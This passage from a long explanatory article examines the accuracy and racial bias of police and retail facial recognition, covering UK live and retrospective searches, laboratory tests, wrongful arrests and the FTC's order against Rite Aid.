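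The number of potential suspects is a poor measure of a search's success because it includes people wrongly matched as well as culprits, and a lower threshold always increases it. To justify a lower threshold, a force would need to know how many of the extra suspects turned out to be the right person. Police Scotland, for one, does not collect that information.

### Replacing the software

Cognitec defends its software by saying that the police use an old version. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database moved to version 5.5 in November 2021 and that the current version is 5.9. A company spokeswoman told the publication that several upgrades since then had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. That is plausible, because NIST's results improved sharply between generations of software, but the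 laboratory tested only the version the police use.

The Home Office has chosen a program from the French company Idemia for a new national face matching service. In December 2025 it said the program could run at settings with no significant difference between groups, and that operational testing would begin in early 2026. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the program with a similar method and dataset. It examined differences in false positives at thresholds below 3,052 on Idemia's own scale, and differences in misses at thresholds above 3,981. This suggests there is a fairly wide range of thresholds in between where neither is a problem. Cognitec 5.5 has no such range.

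This finding also applies to good photographs and a gallery much smaller than the national one. More accurate software can still produce false positives far more often for some groups than for others. CaraComp cites a Federation of American Scientists article reporting that the top-performing system of March 2025 produced false positives 358 times as often for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. Such a ratio matters less if the rates are tiny, so the main test of the Idemia program will be how many false positives it produces when a typical camera still is searched against 16 million photographs.

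### Scottish photographs that cannot be searched

The results from new software also depend on the quality of the photographs already in the gallery. The Scottish review, which the Commissioner carried out with Scotland's police inspectorate, found that a "sizeable portion" of the custody photographs taken in Scotland between 2019 and 2024 could not be searched. A software fault had caused them to be saved below the recommended minimum of 20 kilobytes, and further compression had removed more detail.

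Someone who submits a poor probe image can see its quality, but they can't see when a poor gallery photograph has been left out of the search. The National Physical Laboratory explains that when the software can't extract a face from a gallery photograph, it may record a failure or create an entry that cannot match anything. In the second case the person appears to be enrolled, but no search will return them.

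In a hypothetical example, the police search with clear stills of 100 people they have photographed before, and the software finds 90% of those with a usable photograph. If 20 of the 100 have only an unusable photograph, the software finds 72 people instead of 90. From the results, the police cannot tell the 18 additional misses from searches for people they have never arrested. If the threshold is low, some of these searches will also return a stranger's photograph, because there is no usable photograph of the right person to rank above it.

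The unusable photographs may be one reason Scottish searches so rarely succeed. In 2023–24 Police Scotland's 3,813 searches of the national database produced 57 leads, or 1.5%. Another 193 searches of a separate database of child abuse images, which uses NEC software, produced 24 leads, or 12%. The Commissioner's reported match rate of 2.02% combines the two.

The Scottish figure almost certainly counts something different from the 74% of UK searches that return a possible match. The UK figure covers whatever the software returns, while the Scottish one covers matches and leads that staff accepted. If Scottish searches returned possible matches as often as UK searches do overall, about 2,800 of them would have done so, and staff would have found a lead in only one in 50 of those searches. Most of the faces the software returns would then show someone other than the person sought.

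Nobody can tell how much of the low rate comes from bad gallery photographs, from bad probes or from suspects who have never been arrested. Police Scotland did not record what happened to leads, audit its searches or keep a list of the requests its supervisors refused. The training for its 320 users did not cover the limits of the technology or the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily.

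The Commissioner judged the searches lawful and ethical but of limited overall effectiveness. Staff disagreed about the effectiveness, telling the reviewers that the searches were useful, particularly in child abuse cases. The 57 leads may be worth having if each search takes little time. The 1.5% rate is a problem mainly if the people checking the other candidate lists mistake a stranger for the person sought.

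The Commissioner recommended that Police Scotland improve its photographs before joining the new national service and urged extreme caution about any attempt to reverse the compression. If software invented detail to replace what was lost, that detail would stay in the gallery and affect every later search. Police Scotland said it knew of the fault and would consider the recommendations, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*.

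The problem may extend beyond Scotland. About three million of the 19 million photographs in the national database cannot be searched, and the review does not explain why in every case.

### What the inspectors found in 2026

In December 2025 the Home Office responded to the bias by stating that trained users and investigating officers had always had to check every possible match, and that the police had reissued their training and guidance. It also asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects forces in England and Wales, to examine the searches.

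The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, quotes the main ones. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did too little to corroborate a possible match before acting on it, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action.

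This undermines the Home Office's defence, since an officer who believes the result is evidence has no reason to look for more. The mistake is made by people rather than software, and it also led to Robert Dillon's arrest in Florida. However, the inspectors wrote only of "some" and "a small number" and did not give a rate, so most officers may well follow the rules.

The inspectors also reported that users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces in them, which made the results less reliable. In at least one search in the laboratory's test, a small face in the background caused a false recognition because the software had analysed the wrong person. An operator can prevent this by cropping the picture. The software also lets users mark the position of the eyes by hand, though neither step helps with blur. The laboratory marked the eyes by hand for 28 probes whose results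 looked odd.

Forces also did not always log their searches, CaraComp reports, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the regulator's audits had found similar weaknesses a few months earlier, with weaker compliance in retrospective searches than in live ones. Without a log, nobody can later identify the wrong leads or calculate what share of a force's leads were right.

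Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said that the police remained committed to using the searches ethically and proportionately, and that he was pleased the inspectors had recognised the "exciting possibilities" of the technology. Pete Fussey, a professor at the University of Southampton who used to advise the police on it, replied in effect that officers do not always apply the safeguards, since the law requires meaningful human scrutiny and the inspectors had found officers accepting the computer's suggestions without further checks. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch called the findings alarming. A week earlier, the Home Office had announced in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that it would create an independent watchdog and new legal safeguards.

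### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, an Asian man, for a burglary committed 100 miles away, after a retrospective search wrongly linked him to it. He offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime, but officers took him into custody anyway, according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. His neighbours saw him led away in handcuffs, and he could not work the next day. He has complained about Thames Valley Police.

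The published details do not include the probe image, the similarity score or the number of other candidates, so it is impossible to say whether the image or the software contributed more to the mistake. The laboratory measured a high FPIR for Asian men, which is consistent with the case but cannot show what caused this arrest. The officers' role is clearer, because work meetings normally leave calendar entries and witnesses that police could have checked before detaining him.

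The search could return Choudhury only because the police had kept a photograph from 2021, when they wrongly arrested him. He was then a student in Portsmouth and had been attacked on a night out, and the police released him without further action. The same thing has probably happened to many others. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner estimates that police in England and Wales unlawfully hold hundreds of thousands of custody photographs, despite a 2012 High Court ruling. The inspectors also found pictures that forces should have deleted.

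Every such photograph exposes an innocent person to false matches. Police took a second mugshot of Choudhury after the January arrest, and he fears it will lead to more wrongful arrests. He sometimes needs security clearance for his work.

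## Live face recognition on the street in Wales, England and Western Australia

Police using live face recognition choose the camera, the place and the watchlist, so they can prevent many image faults before anyone walks past. They made little use of this advantage in the first large deployments.

### Cardiff in 2017 and the London trials

South Wales Police scanned crowds in Cardiff on 3 June 2017, the day of the Champions League football final, when about 170,000 people were in the city. The software produced 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 (93%) were wrong, according to the BBC's *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League*. Press reports usually give the figure as 92%. Even if the cameras had scanned all 170,000 people once, there would have been one wrong alert for every 74 people.

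The force blamed "poor quality images" that other agencies, including the European football body Uefa, had supplied for the watchlist, according to a case study by Best Practice AI. This is plausible because the software compares a poor watchlist photograph with everyone who walks past, whereas a blurred face in the crowd affects only that person's comparisons. Researchers later found in training data that pictures with hardly any usable face can also resemble many different people, so a few bad photographs could have set off a large share of the alerts. But the force chose to put those photographs on the list and to use a threshold that they could pass, so the settings were at fault as well as the images.

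Chief Constable Matt Jukes said that officers took no action on the wrong alerts and nobody was wrongly arrested. A spokesman added that no member of the public had complained, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. Human review may have worked better here than in the laboratory because many of the mistakes were probably crude.

The benefits are harder to establish. The BBC reported 450 arrests in the nine months to spring 2018, but Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* reports only 93 from 2017 to 2024, across more than 150 live deployments. The larger figure probably includes arrests that followed searches with saved images. From 2017 to 2024 the force spent more than £3.5 million on face recognition, and its false alerts fell steeply.

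In London, the Metropolitan Police (the Met) held ten trials between 2016 and early 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched the last six, in Soho, Romford and Stratford, and published *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* in July 2019. Davies (2019) reported for ABC News that the software made 42 matches in those six trials, and that the researchers could say with "absolute confidence" that eight were correct.

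Headlines reported this as an 81% error rate, which counts every unconfirmed match as a mistake. Nobody learns whether the software was right if officers dismiss an alert or the person disappears into the crowd, so the true share of wrong alerts was at most 81%. According to Tony Thompson's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (2019), the researchers urged the Met to stop the trials, and the Met attacked their findings. The sample was also very small, with 42 alerts in six trials.

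### Better cameras, stricter thresholds and new watchlists

The Met began using live face recognition regularly in January 2020, with software from NEC. The fullest public account of how it works now is Holgate and Farbey's judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), which decided a challenge to the force's policy.

The cameras are usually on or near a marked van. Operators define a "zone of recognition", the part of the view where the camera can capture faces reliably, and the software compares only the people who pass through it. This limits the distance between the camera and each face, and a well-chosen site makes people walk towards the lens. Narrow pavements, bins and trees rule out some sites. The Met must also get a senior officer's permission for each deployment and keep logs, which may help explain why the data protection regulator's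 audits found better compliance in live use than in retrospective searches.

The policy sets rules for watchlist photographs, which were the weak point in Cardiff. It also limits who can be on a list and requires the Met to delete each list within 24 hours. The lists are still long, averaging 15,537 people across 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, with none shorter than 13,419. Some lists in 2023 and 2024 were exactly the same length, which suggests that the Met used the same list in more than one place. On average, a deployment identified 0.06% of the people on its list, or about nine.

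The Met also raised its threshold, and the record before and after allows a rough comparison.

| Period | Threshold | False alerts | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 0.60 until June, then 0.62 and 0.64 | 1 per 33,435 faces | 2.1% |
| 11 September to 31 December 2024 | 0.64 | None | 0% of 453 |

If 2.1% of the later alerts had been false, there would have been nine or ten false alerts, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. The new threshold can't fully explain it, because the Met introduced its new policy, with new watchlist rules, on 11 September.

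The stricter setting probably caused the system to miss more wanted people. The figures for the first period imply about one alert for every 700 faces, while in the year from September 2024 the Met had one for every 1,450 or more. Only about one in 50 of the earlier alerts was false, so most of the drop must have been in correct alerts. Shorter lists of eligible people or different sites may explain some of it. The rest would be wanted people who walked past unnoticed, whom the published figures do not count.

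Fixed cameras can do as well as a van if the police choose the site. From October 2025 to March 2026 the Met used static cameras in Croydon, south London, which scanned 470,000 faces and produced one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 170 arrests and a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared with the same months a year earlier. The arrests are a clear result, but without a comparison with similar areas, the fall in crime could have other causes.

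### The laboratory's 2023 test

The Met and South Wales Police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test NEC's NeoFace V4, and Mansfield reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023). The laboratory used the 2022 footage of volunteers walking past police cameras, and later tested the rival Corsight program on the same footage.

| Threshold | Watchlist | False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Differences between groups |
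|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10,000 people | 0.017%, or 1 in 6,000 | Not statistically significant |
| 0.60 | 1,000 people | 0.002%, or 1 in 60,000 | Not statistically significant |
| Below 0.60 | – | Higher | More false positives for Black people |

The rates come from the judgment. The test found no significant difference by race, age or gender at thresholds of 0.6 and above, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. Tony Mansfield, who ran the test, told MPs in May 2023 that the system was biased against Black people at low thresholds, according to Vumetric's *Facial recog system used by Met Police shows racial bias* (2023). Police in England and Wales have relied heavily on this test. Computer Weekly reported that the Met and South Wales Police adopted 0.6 as their threshold.

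Finding no statistically significant difference between groups does not show that their error rates are equal, especially when errors are rare. The footage contains nearly 4,000 passes, so at a rate of 1 in 6,000 the software would raise fewer than one false alert. By the formula for gallery size, it would raise about 12 even with all 180,000 custody photographs as its watchlist. With so few errors to divide among groups, the test could detect only a very large difference.

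The bias below 0.6 suggests that Black volunteers probably had higher scores than other groups when compared with strangers. A higher threshold cuts off most of these scores for every group, so fewer innocent people trigger an alert, but the few who still do above 0.6 may be mostly Black. The laboratory's test of the Police National Database software showed a similar pattern.

NEC's software raised fewer false alerts on the street than expected from the test. The 130 deployments scanned 1,707,194 faces, which would mean about 285 false alerts at the test's rate of 1 in 6,000, but the Met recorded at most 12. The higher threshold explains part of the difference. The crowd also differs from the test volunteers, and officers on the street decide whether an alert was correct.

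### Two ways to count a wrong alert

From September 2024 to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces, had 2,077 alerts, ten of which it classed as false, and made 962 arrests, according to its annual report. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) adds that over a quarter of the arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls.

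The South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* gives totals of over 3.5 million faces and 1,010 arrests for the calendar year 2025. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, said there were 12 false alerts "last year" and that none led to an arrest.

Fewer than half of the 2,067 correct alerts in the annual report led to an arrest. Besides suspects, the Met's watchlists include people under court orders, whom officers may stop only to check that they are keeping to the conditions.

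Police in Western Australia ran a similar trial from 22 June to 31 October 2026, with 100 deployments at 43 places. They scanned 1,380,882 faces and received 292 alerts, nine of them wrong, according to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. They made 122 arrests, spoke to 146 registered sex offenders and identified ten people they had welfare concerns about. The force gives its error rate as 0.00065%, which is the share of scanned faces that led to a wrong alert. Of the alerts, 3.1% were wrong.

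Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The rate per face is the chance that a passer-by triggers a false alert. The share of alerts that are false is the chance that an officer who receives an alert is looking at the wrong person. The rate per face looks tiny because almost no one who walks past is on the watchlist, while the share of false alerts depends heavily on how many wanted people happen to pass. Four recent deployments show how far apart the two figures can be.

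| Police force | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong | Wrong per face | Wrong share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 1 in 300,000 | 0.5% |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 1 in 153,000 | 3.1% |
| Essex, 2023–25 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 1 in 383,000 | 1.6% |
| British Transport Police pilot | Over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 330,000 | 100% |

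The Essex figures come from Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025). The last row comes from *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which called the pilot's figures "laughable". The railway police's false alert rate per face was as good as the Met's, but their cameras found nobody on the watchlist, and the only person they flagged was not on it. At the Met's rate, 330,000 faces would have produced more than 200 alerts, so the railway police probably had a much shorter watchlist, or few of the people on it used those stations.

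Western Australia's results vary in the same way. At the Perth Royal Show, a large agricultural fair, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts, compared with the 47 expected at the trial's average rate. If wrong alerts were spread evenly across all the faces scanned in the trial, one or two occurred at the show. About 10% of the alerts there would then have been wrong, even though the software, the threshold and each visitor's risk of a wrong alert were the same as elsewhere.

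A force can therefore improve one figure without making the system any more accurate. If it adds wanted people who are likely to pass the cameras, a smaller share of alerts will be wrong, but every passer-by will be more likely to be wrongly matched because the watchlist is longer. Almost any system sounds nearly perfect when its error rate is given per face scanned. In Cardiff, 93% of alerts were wrong, but the rate per face would have been about 1.4% if the cameras scanned each visitor once.

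Small deployments provide very little evidence on either measure. In November 2025 the Home Office scanned 2,038 faces over three days at the Welsh port of Holyhead, with a threshold of 0.64 and a watchlist of 1,942 people. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) reports no alerts. With so few faces, even a system that wrongly flagged one person in 6,000 would have a 71% chance of producing no false alerts.

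Neither measure includes the wanted people who pass without an alert. In the Corsight test, about one in ten volunteers passed without an alert at a threshold of 55.

### The race of people wrongly flagged

Eight of the ten false alerts in the Met's annual report involved Black people. The force said this came from "a very small sample size" and that any imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force promised to keep the figures under review.

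Whether chance could explain the imbalance depends on the share of false alerts expected to involve Black people if the software treated everyone alike. The next table gives the probability that eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people, for several expected shares.

| Expected share of false alerts | Chance of eight or more out of ten |
|---|---|
| 13.5%, the Black share of London's population in 2021 | About 4 in a million |
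| 30% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |

Statisticians usually call a result significant if the probability of it arising by chance is below 5%. The Met's reply is therefore correct only if one would expect about half of all false alerts to involve Black people.

Black people's expected share of false alerts is certainly higher than 13.5%. The Met places cameras in areas with high crime rates, and critics object that these often have large Black communities. The watchlist also matters, because a passer-by is most likely to resemble someone of the same race and sex. If 40% of the passers-by and 60% of the people on the list were Black, and the software mistook people only for others in their own group and equally often in each group, half of the false alerts would fall on Black people. If 30% of the passers-by and 50% of the people on the list were Black, the share would be 30%. The make-up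 of the crowd and the list could explain the imbalance only if both were much less white than London as a whole.

The Met's better argument is that false alerts are rare for everyone. If 30% of the three million faces belonged to Black people, about one in 112,000 of their scans produced a false alert, compared with one in a million for everyone else. The risk to any individual is small, but on that assumption it is about nine times as high for Black people.

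Essex Police paused its live cameras in 2026 because a study suggested racial bias. Only one of the force's 61 earlier alerts had been wrong, but a single false alert can't show whether error rates differ between groups. A force's own count of alerts also can't show whether the software finds more of the wanted people in one group than in another. If it does, police would stop people from that group more often than the watchlist alone would justify, even if every alert were correct. Only a test with known volunteers can measure this second kind of bias.

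The National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight, whose software Essex police used, does not settle the dispute over false alerts. At a threshold of 55, three people accounted for all the false alerts, which is too few to measure differences between ethnic groups. The laboratory's method is right, but it had too few volunteers for the strict thresholds that police now use. Tests with several thousand volunteers, or much larger watchlists, would produce enough errors to compare the groups.

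Western Australia's police also rely on the British laboratory's result, citing it as evidence of "minimal demographic variation in controlled environments". Their software appears to come from NEC, based on the company's logo in a police video, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. The British volunteers were Asian, Black and white, so the laboratory's result can't show how the software performs on Aboriginal faces. That is the most important thing for the force's forthcoming internal evaluation to check, as its headline results do not break down the nine wrong alerts by race. *Western Australia Police criticized for cutting corners on LFR consultation, PIA* (Burt, 2026) reports that the state's privacy watchdog and Aboriginal advocates called the consultation before the trial rushed and inadequate.

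### Shaun Thompson and his brother

On 23 February 2024 live cameras near London Bridge station matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker from London, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. A court wanted the brother for breaking bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson. Officers doubted that they had the right person but still questioned Thompson, made him prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. They let Thompson go after looking at police records about his brother and a copy of his own passport photograph on his phone.

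A better camera might not have prevented this alert, because brothers can look very alike even in perfect pictures. The threshold then was 0.6, and the judgment doesn't give Thompson's score, so it isn't clear whether today's threshold of 0.64 would have prevented it. Once the officers doubted the match, they had less reason to hold Thompson, and his passport photograph was a quicker check than fingerprints. Under the Met's current policy, an alert alone should not be taken as grounds for arrest, search or detention.

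The average risk of a false alert can also mislead, because siblings of people on the list can face a much higher risk. At one false alert per 300,000 faces, someone who passes a camera 500 times a year would have about a one in 600 chance of a false alert in that year. Most people will never have one, but a man whose brother is on the list may have one whenever he walks past. Thompson says he is afraid that it will happen again.

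Human review does not reliably catch false alerts. Of the 12 between January and October 2025, officers decided not to approach the person in four cases, and the other eight led to some contact with an innocent passer-by. Such contact is less serious than an arrest, and the policy expects officers to approach people in most cases. Officers in Cardiff had far more false alerts to dismiss, but the false alerts that pass a strict threshold are mostly close lookalikes, which are harder to reject.

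Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court in May 2024. The force then rewrote its policy, and in December it agreed to pay Thompson a settlement. The two claimants then challenged the new policy. They accepted that the Met may use live face recognition but argued that the rules gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use it, breaching the rights to private life, free expression and assembly.

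Much of the argument concerned how much of London the policy covers. It allows cameras in crime "hotspots", small areas in the top quarter of their police district for crime or for the rise in crime. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research who gave evidence for the claimants, first estimated that the police could use this rule to justify cameras in 85% of London. He lowered the figure to 62% when he counted only roads and paths. The Met estimated 7.6% after removing private land, rivers and other unusable places from the hotspots. The judges refused to admit Utley's reports, because a rule that covers a large area can still be clear.

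The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. Its *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the policy limits why and where police can use live face recognition and whom they can put on a watchlist, and that officers must weigh the effect on people's rights each time. South Wales Police's policy lacked such limits when an earlier claimant, Ed Bridges, won in the Court of Appeal in 2020. Thompson and Carlo planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer, and Big Brother Watch is asking the public to support them.

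The ruling does not establish that the system is accurate or fair to different groups. The judges stressed that the merits of the technology were not theirs to decide. The claimants didn't challenge the 2023 laboratory test, and the judges described the argument about race as "no more than faintly asserted". Rowley went further than the court when he said the judgment shows "fairness, accuracy and accountability were part of the design".

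### Checks by phone

British officers can also search with a phone app, which the Metropolitan Police calls an "operator initiated" tool in *Live Facial Recognition*. The 2023 laboratory tests covered this use as well as live and retrospective searches, according to Science and Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023).

In a South Wales trial, 60 officers used a facial recognition app 42 times on 35 people. Biometric Update's *South Wales Police claim success with facial recognition app trial* lists 11 arrests, four people reported for a summons and five cases in which police protected someone at risk. The officers identified a shoplifter who had given false details, a missing 15-year-old who would not say who he was, and an intoxicated man who could not speak to them. The last two are among the best uses of face recognition, because the person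 needed help and the police had few other ways to identify them.

The trial was far too small to measure the error rate. Even if all 42 results had been right, the true rate could have been as high as 7%. The officers also used the app more times than there were people to identify, so they must have searched for some people more than once, perhaps because the first picture had failed.

Conditions change each time an officer uses a phone. A phone picture 4,000 pixels wide that covers 1.4 metres from a metre away has about 180 pixels between the eyes. From five metres away it has only 36, and the app may also shrink the picture before searching. The person may turn away or keep moving, and the light may come from a street lamp or the headlights of a police car. Van operators choose a site and can check the picture before they start, while an officer with a phone has a few seconds, often with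 someone who does not want to be photographed.

US immigration officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to compare people they stop with government photographs, including pictures taken at the border. Such a gallery is thousands of times as long as a London watchlist. If it held 100 million faces and the software made one false match in a billion comparisons, a very low rate, about one in ten searches for someone not in the gallery would still return a stranger. A poor picture could also make the app name a stranger when the right person is in the gallery.

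It makes sense to retake a blurred picture, but this works less well if officers keep taking new ones until the app returns a name. When the person is not in the gallery, each new picture is another chance for a stranger to score above the threshold.

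## Rite Aid's in-store system and the order against it

Shops also scan people as they walk in, but they have no custody photographs for comparison. They often build a watchlist from their own cameras, so both pictures in a comparison can be poor. The best-documented case is Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain. Progressive Grocer reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused the chain of using face recognition carelessly in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020.

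The complaint the FTC (2023) filed in December 2023 describes a private watchlist in unusual detail because it draws on Rite Aid's alert records and internal messages. The two sides settled, so no court has tested the allegations.

### How the system worked

Most of the stores with the system were in and around large cities such as New York, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Detroit. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and instructed employees not to mention it to customers or reporters.

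Staff added people to the watchlist if they suspected them of a crime in a store, or if police had circulated a notice about them. They took stills from security video, saved frames from the face recognition cameras or took photographs with their phones. Some photographed a driving licence or a video screen, as the officer in Robert Dillon's case did.

Rite Aid trained its store security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" in its watchlist, which grew to at least tens of thousands of people. The company generally kept their pictures indefinitely, whereas the Metropolitan Police must delete each of its watchlists within 24 hours.

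When a customer's similarity score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its supplier, the software sent an alert to employees' work phones. The alert showed the two pictures and an instruction, but usually not the score, so employees usually couldn't tell a match just above the threshold from a very strong one. Mueller and colleagues found that hiding the score also makes people more inclined to answer "match".

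Employees were supposed to follow the instruction if they believed the match. There were four main kinds:

- "Approach and Identify", on most entries, meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.
- "Observe and Provide Customer Service" meant watching the person.
- "Pharmacy Patient – Escort to Pharmacy" applied to people who needed the pharmacy counter.
- "911 Alert" meant telling the police that a potentially violent or dangerous person had come in.

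To "identify" someone, an employee had to call out the name on the entry. By July 2020 most entries had no name, so employees could not do this check for them. Employees still recorded thousands of cases in which they asked a customer to leave because of an alert for a nameless entry. When the instruction was to observe the customer or offer customer service, they recorded asking the customer to leave more often than observing.

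### Pictures that matched customers across the country

Rite Aid's written standards for watchlist pictures required an evenly lit face with both ears visible, no glasses and a neutral expression. These are roughly the rules for passport photos, and shop cameras rarely meet them. Staff regularly enrolled faces that were turned away, partly hidden, overexposed or too dark. One employee told the supplier that most pictures from the face recognition cameras were inadequate because the cameras did not adjust to changing daylight and many thefts happened at night.

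Enforcing the standards would probably have meant giving up much of the watchlist, which conflicted with the aim of enrolling as many people as possible. But the first supplier had warned Rite Aid that enrolling someone without a good photograph was not useful.

A bad watchlist picture can also match many strangers. This probably happened in Cardiff in 2017, and Rite Aid's records are stronger evidence of it. The FTC describes four entries in detail.

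| Where staff enrolled the picture | Alerts | Where the alerts occurred | What staff recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Bronx, New York | Over 1,000 in at most 11 weeks | Over 99% in or near Los Angeles | An outcome for under 3%, always "Bad Match" |
| Near Seattle | Hundreds in eight months | Over half near New York, a quarter around Los Angeles, under 10% near Seattle | "Bad Match" in over three-quarters of recorded outcomes |
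| Norfolk, Virginia | Hundreds in eight months | Mostly near Detroit, New York and Philadelphia | Over 100 "Bad Matches" |
| Not given | Over 900 in five days | Over 130 stores across the country | Some customers asked to leave |

The last entry produced about seven alerts per store in five days. The customers and cameras differed between stores, but the enrolled picture was the same, so the fault was almost certainly in that picture or in the way the software processed it. The Bronx entry is harder to explain, because a picture that resembled everyone should have caused alerts in many cities, and this one caused them almost only around Los Angeles.

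Between December 2019 and July 2020, the system sent over 5,000 alerts in stores more than 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the person. Some of these may have been correct, since enrolled people can travel. More than 2,000 alerts came so soon after an alert for the same entry in a distant place that one person could not plausibly have caused both, so at least one alert in each pair must be wrong. These counts leave out an unknown number of false matches in the city where staff enrolled the picture.

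Rite Aid left entries active even after they produced alerts in New York and Los Angeles on the same day, although a simple automatic rule could have suspended them. In one case an executive told the supplier that a picture uploaded earlier that day had caused "dozens of false alerts". The instruction attached to that picture was to contact the police.

### No test before use, and few records afterwards

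The FTC alleges that Rite Aid never tested the software's accuracy before using it and never asked either of its two suppliers for test results. The first supplier's contract disclaimed all responsibility for false identifications. The second supplier's alerts described each match as only "probable" and advised discretion. Rite Aid ran a pilot in a few stores but did not measure false alerts there. The only risk listed in an internal presentation in favor of expansion was how the media and customers would react.

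Rite Aid could not calculate an error rate afterwards either. Its first system had no way to record what happened after an alert. The second let employees mark an alert as a "Bad Match", and company policy required them to record an outcome for every alert, but they recorded none for about two-thirds of them.

The workload does not seem to explain this. The Bronx entry's 1,000 alerts were nearly 5% of the total for the period, so the total was just over 20,000. The 130 stores in the last row of the table were a majority of those with the system, so probably fewer than 300 stores had it. On these figures, each store received about one alert per day, few enough for someone to check each one and write down the result.

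Rite Aid also did very little to prepare employees to judge faces. Its policy called for one or two hours of training, but the company almost never verified that anyone had received it. The training materials covered how to use the app and add new entries, but barely mentioned false matches. Some employees used the system without authorisation or training.

### Who was stopped

About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in other areas. Stores in those other areas were therefore about six times as likely to have the system. Even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone, its mistakes would have happened disproportionately in Black, Asian and Latino neighbourhoods.

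The FTC also stated in its press release that false positives were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian communities than in mainly white ones. The complaint supports this indirectly, since alerts in the Black and Asian areas were significantly more likely to have low scores, and low-scoring alerts were more likely to be wrong. The same was true of alerts for entries with typically female names. The FTC gives no false-alert rate for any group, so the size of the difference is unknown. The software, badly exposed pictures of dark skin and the make-up of the watchlist could each have contributed.

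A higher threshold would have removed many of the mistakes in these neighbourhoods but, with pictures this poor, probably many correct matches too.

In one incident, the system matched a Black woman with a picture that Rite Aid employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the match was wrong. Alerts normally showed employees both pictures, and seeing the difference here required no training.

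In another incident, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Her mother told the company she had missed work because her daughter was so distressed. Other customers complained that staff had accused them of shoplifting in front of their children, colleagues or employers, and several believed staff had stopped them because of their race. Since these were pharmacies, a false alert could also keep someone from buying medicine.

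"We fundamentally disagree with the facial recognition allegations", Rite Aid said in a statement quoted in TheBlaze's *Rite Aid banned from using AI facial recognition tech*. The company described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores. Most Rite Aid stores never had the system, but "pilot" is a poor description of something that ran for eight years by the FTC's account, had tens of thousands of people on its watchlist and led employees to call the police. The statement also doesn't explain the alerts on opposite coasts, which are the strongest part of the FTC's case because they don't depend on anyone's memory or judgement.

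### What the order requires

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which a federal judge signed on 23 February 2024, bars Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security or surveillance in any shop, pharmacy or online store. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

Rite Aid also had 45 days to delete all the customer photographs and videos it had collected or used for the system, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them. If it had deleted only the photographs, their embeddings would still have worked as a watchlist. The company had to find the outside firms that had received the material and instruct them to delete it too.

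The order then sets conditions for any later system. They also cover security systems that recognise people by voice or gait, which the five-year ban does not. Rite Aid must:

- test the system before use and at least once a year, with volunteers who have agreed to it, in conditions that closely match those in its stores;
- measure how often the results are wrong, using outside evidence such as identity documents, and look for significant differences by race, sex, age and disability;
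- write and enforce quality standards for the pictures, and check every year that its cameras can meet them;
- review the watchlist at least monthly and remove any picture that fails the standards, lacks a reasonable basis or has been linked to two or more wrong results;
- record for every alert whether it was wrong and what employees did about it.

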